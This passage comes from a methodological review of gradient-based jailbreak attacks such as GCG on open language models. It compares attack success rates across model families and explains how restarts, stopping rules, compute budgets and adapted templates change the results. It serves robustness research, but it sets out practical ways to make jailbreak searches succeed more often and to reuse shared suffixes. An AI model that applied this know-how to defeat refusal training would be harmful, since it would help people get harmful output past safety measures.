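On AdvBench, the average attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-chat was 26.7% with universal suffixes and 38% with individual ones, using the same number of candidates. Universal suffixes surprisingly did better in the original paper, but that advantage disappears when results are averaged over several runs. None of the ten runs came close to the original 84%, but they used fewer candidates and fewer requests than the original search, so that result could still have been luck.

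A single run could also easily reverse the ranking of two families. The best AdvBench suffix for Llama-2-7B-chat had a success rate more than 20 points higher than the worst one for Mistral. On average, though, attacks on Mistral still succeeded more often, by about 30 points on AdvBench and 18 on HarmBench.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, Li and colleagues report an average HarmBench success rate nearly three times the 20.0% that Mazeika and colleagues report for universal suffixes. Even Li and colleagues' worst run exceeded 20.0%. Some difference in the search or the prompt must therefore contribute to the gap, along with chance variation between runs of the same setup.

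### Restarts

An attacker who fails once can run the search again from a different starting point or with different random choices. If r tries are independent and each has a probability p of success, the overall chance follows the same formula as for repeated responses:

1 − (1 − p)^r

If each try has a 30% chance of success on one model and a 3% chance on another, five independent tries on each raise the chance of at least one success to 83% and 14%, respectively. The gap between the models grows from 27 to 69 percentage points. The attacker would need about 59 tries to reach 83% on the harder model.

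Some requests are harder than others, so repeated tries on the same request are not independent. Suppose p, the chance that a single try succeeds, averages 30% across requests. If the search always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, restarts achieve nothing. If each try instead has a 60% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, five tries bring the success rate to just under 50%. The formula for independent tries gives 83%, which is far too high in both cases.

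The transfer attacks by Zou and colleagues on GPT-4 show this effect. One suffix worked on 34.5% of requests and another on 29.1%. If these successes had been independent, at least one of the two would have worked on about 54%. The researchers tried four suffixes on each request, including one made by joining the other three, and succeeded on only 46.9%, so the suffixes evidently tended to work on the same requests.

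Restarts also change what a success rate measures. The ten-run average from Tan and colleagues estimates how well a single run works, while the best-three average from Qi and colleagues is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. For Llama-2-7B-chat on AdvBench, Li and colleagues' best run was twice as successful as their average run. A paper that reports only its best suffix will make a model look much easier to attack than a paper that runs the same search and reports the average.

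Meade and colleagues recommend that researchers state the number of runs behind each result. They call a search unreliable if most runs fail to find a good suffix. By that standard, GCG was unreliable on the models trained for safety with preference optimization. An attacker may not mind, because a search for a universal suffix needs to succeed only once, and other people can then reuse the suffix with almost no effort. Meade and colleagues argue that their 24-hour searches already used more computation than an average attacker has, but this matters less if one well-equipped attacker can share the result.

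### When to stop and which suffix to keep

Researchers can stop a search after a fixed number of steps, when the target loss falls below a threshold, or when a judge rates the model's full response as a successful attack. Meade and colleagues stopped once the loss reached a threshold. For tests on other models, they used the suffix from the step with the lowest loss.

This rule assumes that a lower target loss means a better suffix. The assumption holds best when the target phrase is the attacker's actual goal. In one of *Claudini*'s experiments, the attack had to make a safety classifier output a particular verdict, and the methods with lower average loss on new requests also had higher success rates. In a jailbreak, however, the target phrase is only the beginning of the answer.

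Li and colleagues found that GCG with the original number of candidates made Llama-2-7B-chat produce the exact target phrase for 60% of requests but a harmful response for only 44%. At least 16 of the 100 suffixes therefore produced the phrase without a harmful answer. The two rates for Mistral were 95% and 92%. A search that stops as soon as the phrase appears would stop too early more often on Llama-2-chat than on Mistral, which would make Llama-2-chat look harder to attack than it is.

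The suffix with the lowest loss may not be the one that works best on other models. Zou and colleagues tracked a universal suffix as GCG optimized it on four Vicuna and Guanaco models. During the first half of the run, the loss fell quickly and the suffix worked increasingly well on models outside the search. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on those outside models began to fall. Zou and colleagues interpret this as possible overfitting to the models used in the search.

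One remedy is to save suffixes from many steps and judge the full response to each. This can find successes that testing only the lowest-loss suffix would miss, but it also gives the attack many more chances per request.

### Comparing models at equal computation

*Claudini* gives each method a fixed number of arithmetic operations so that differences in hardware and running time do not affect the comparison. One of its tests uses harmless targets to measure the search separately from refusal. Each target is ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A 15-token suffix has to make the model produce them without any preceding request.

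The budget of 10¹⁷ operations allows roughly 280,000 evaluations of a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of about 25 tokens, if we ignore the chat template and gradient computation. This makes the search about as large as the original GCG search. With this budget, plain GCG reached an average loss of 4.15 on Llama-2-7B, 3.55 on Llama-3-8B, 5.04 on Gemma-7B and 7.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

The test did not include Vicuna or Mistral, so it provides no direct evidence about the largest gap in jailbreak success. Vocabulary size also affects the loss. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4 per token with Llama-2's 32,000 tokens and 12.5 with Gemma's 256,000. If the reported losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, Gemma's larger vocabulary could account for the small difference between Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B.

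Vocabulary size doesn't explain Qwen2.5's result as easily, because its loss is much higher than that of Gemma, which has the largest vocabulary. GCG was worst at making Qwen2.5 produce random text, yet Du and colleagues found that it jailbroke Qwen2.5-7B four times as often as Llama-3-8B. Refusal training is therefore a more likely source of Llama-3's resistance to jailbreaks than a general difficulty in controlling its output with a suffix. However, random tokens are an unusual target, and results for them may not reflect how hard it is to make a model produce ordinary sentences.

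The ranking of models changes with the attack algorithm, even when the amount of computation stays the same. One of the best methods the AI agents designed reduced the average loss to 0.27 on Qwen2.5 and 0.77 on Llama-3. On Llama-2 the loss was 4.49, slightly worse than with plain GCG, even though the agents had used Llama-2 as a development model for many of their experiments. Qwen2.5 went from the hardest of the four models to attack to the easiest. Fixing the number of operations makes the comparison fairer, but the results still show only how well each model resists one particular algorithm.

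### Attacks adapted to each model

By 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues had combined a handwritten template, random search and reused starting suffixes, and reported a 100% success rate on all three sizes of Llama-2-chat and on Gemma-7B. They also reached 100% on R2D2 with a different template. Each result covers 50 requests, so the true rates could be a few points lower.

These attacks used fewer evaluations than GCG. Random search tests one change per iteration, and the researchers allowed up to 10,000 iterations per run, about 4% of the 256,000 evaluations in the original GCG budget. They also allowed up to ten restarts, but report that one was enough in most cases. Each evaluation took more compute because the handwritten template made the prompt longer, and the count excludes the human effort of writing the template.

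Much of the attack's effectiveness evidently came from the handwritten instructions in its template and its special starting suffixes, rather than from the search algorithm. When *Claudini* ran this random search without either, the average loss on Llama-2-7B was 9.82, far above the 4.15 for GCG, which relies on computation alone.

A low GCG success rate shows that a model is hard to attack with one method under one budget, but it does not establish that the model is safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no single method works on every model, and they recommend testing each model with attacks designed for it.

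### The gap under newer attacks

More recent attacks have narrowed the gap between families but not clearly closed it. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with a new attack that uses a second language model to propose readable text instead of GCG's nonsense tokens. Each attack had up to an hour for each of 48 JailbreakBench requests, and HarmBench's classifier judged the responses.

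| Model | Direct request (%) | GCG (%) | New attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 77.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 68.8 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2 | 4.2 | 70.8 |

The difference between Mistral and Llama-3-8B fell from 77 points with GCG to about 15 with the new attack, and the difference between Mistral and Llama-3-70B fell from 73 to 29. Most of Llama-3's resistance to GCG in this comparison therefore does not carry over to the new attack.

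GCG's 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B also understates how well the attack can work. To save memory, Turbal and colleagues stored every model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format. When they repeated the attack on an uncompressed Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests. They suggest that compression makes the gradient less accurate. GCG still succeeded often on the compressed Mistral and Qwen2.5, perhaps because a less accurate search is good enough on a model that is easier to attack.

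After the new attack found prompts that produced the target phrase, it kept searching, used another model to rate the full responses, and selected the most promising prompt from at least eight. GCG used its original selection procedure, so some of the improvement could come from the new attack having more candidates to choose from. Giving GCG the same selection stage would show how much.

The remaining difference between the Llama-3 models and the other two is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On Llama-3-8B the new attack failed on 7 of 48 requests, compared with none on Mistral and one on Qwen2.5. The 70-billion-parameter model runs more slowly, so the one-hour limit allowed less searching, which may partly explain the attack's 70.8% success rate on it.

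Neither *Claudini* nor Turbal and colleagues used their new attacks to jailbreak Vicuna or Llama-2-chat, the two models with the best-documented gap in attack success. *Claudini* did test a version of Llama-3 that its developers had trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in its input. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning. However, the attack only had to make the model output a single harmless word, so this success rate can't be compared with success rates for harmful requests.
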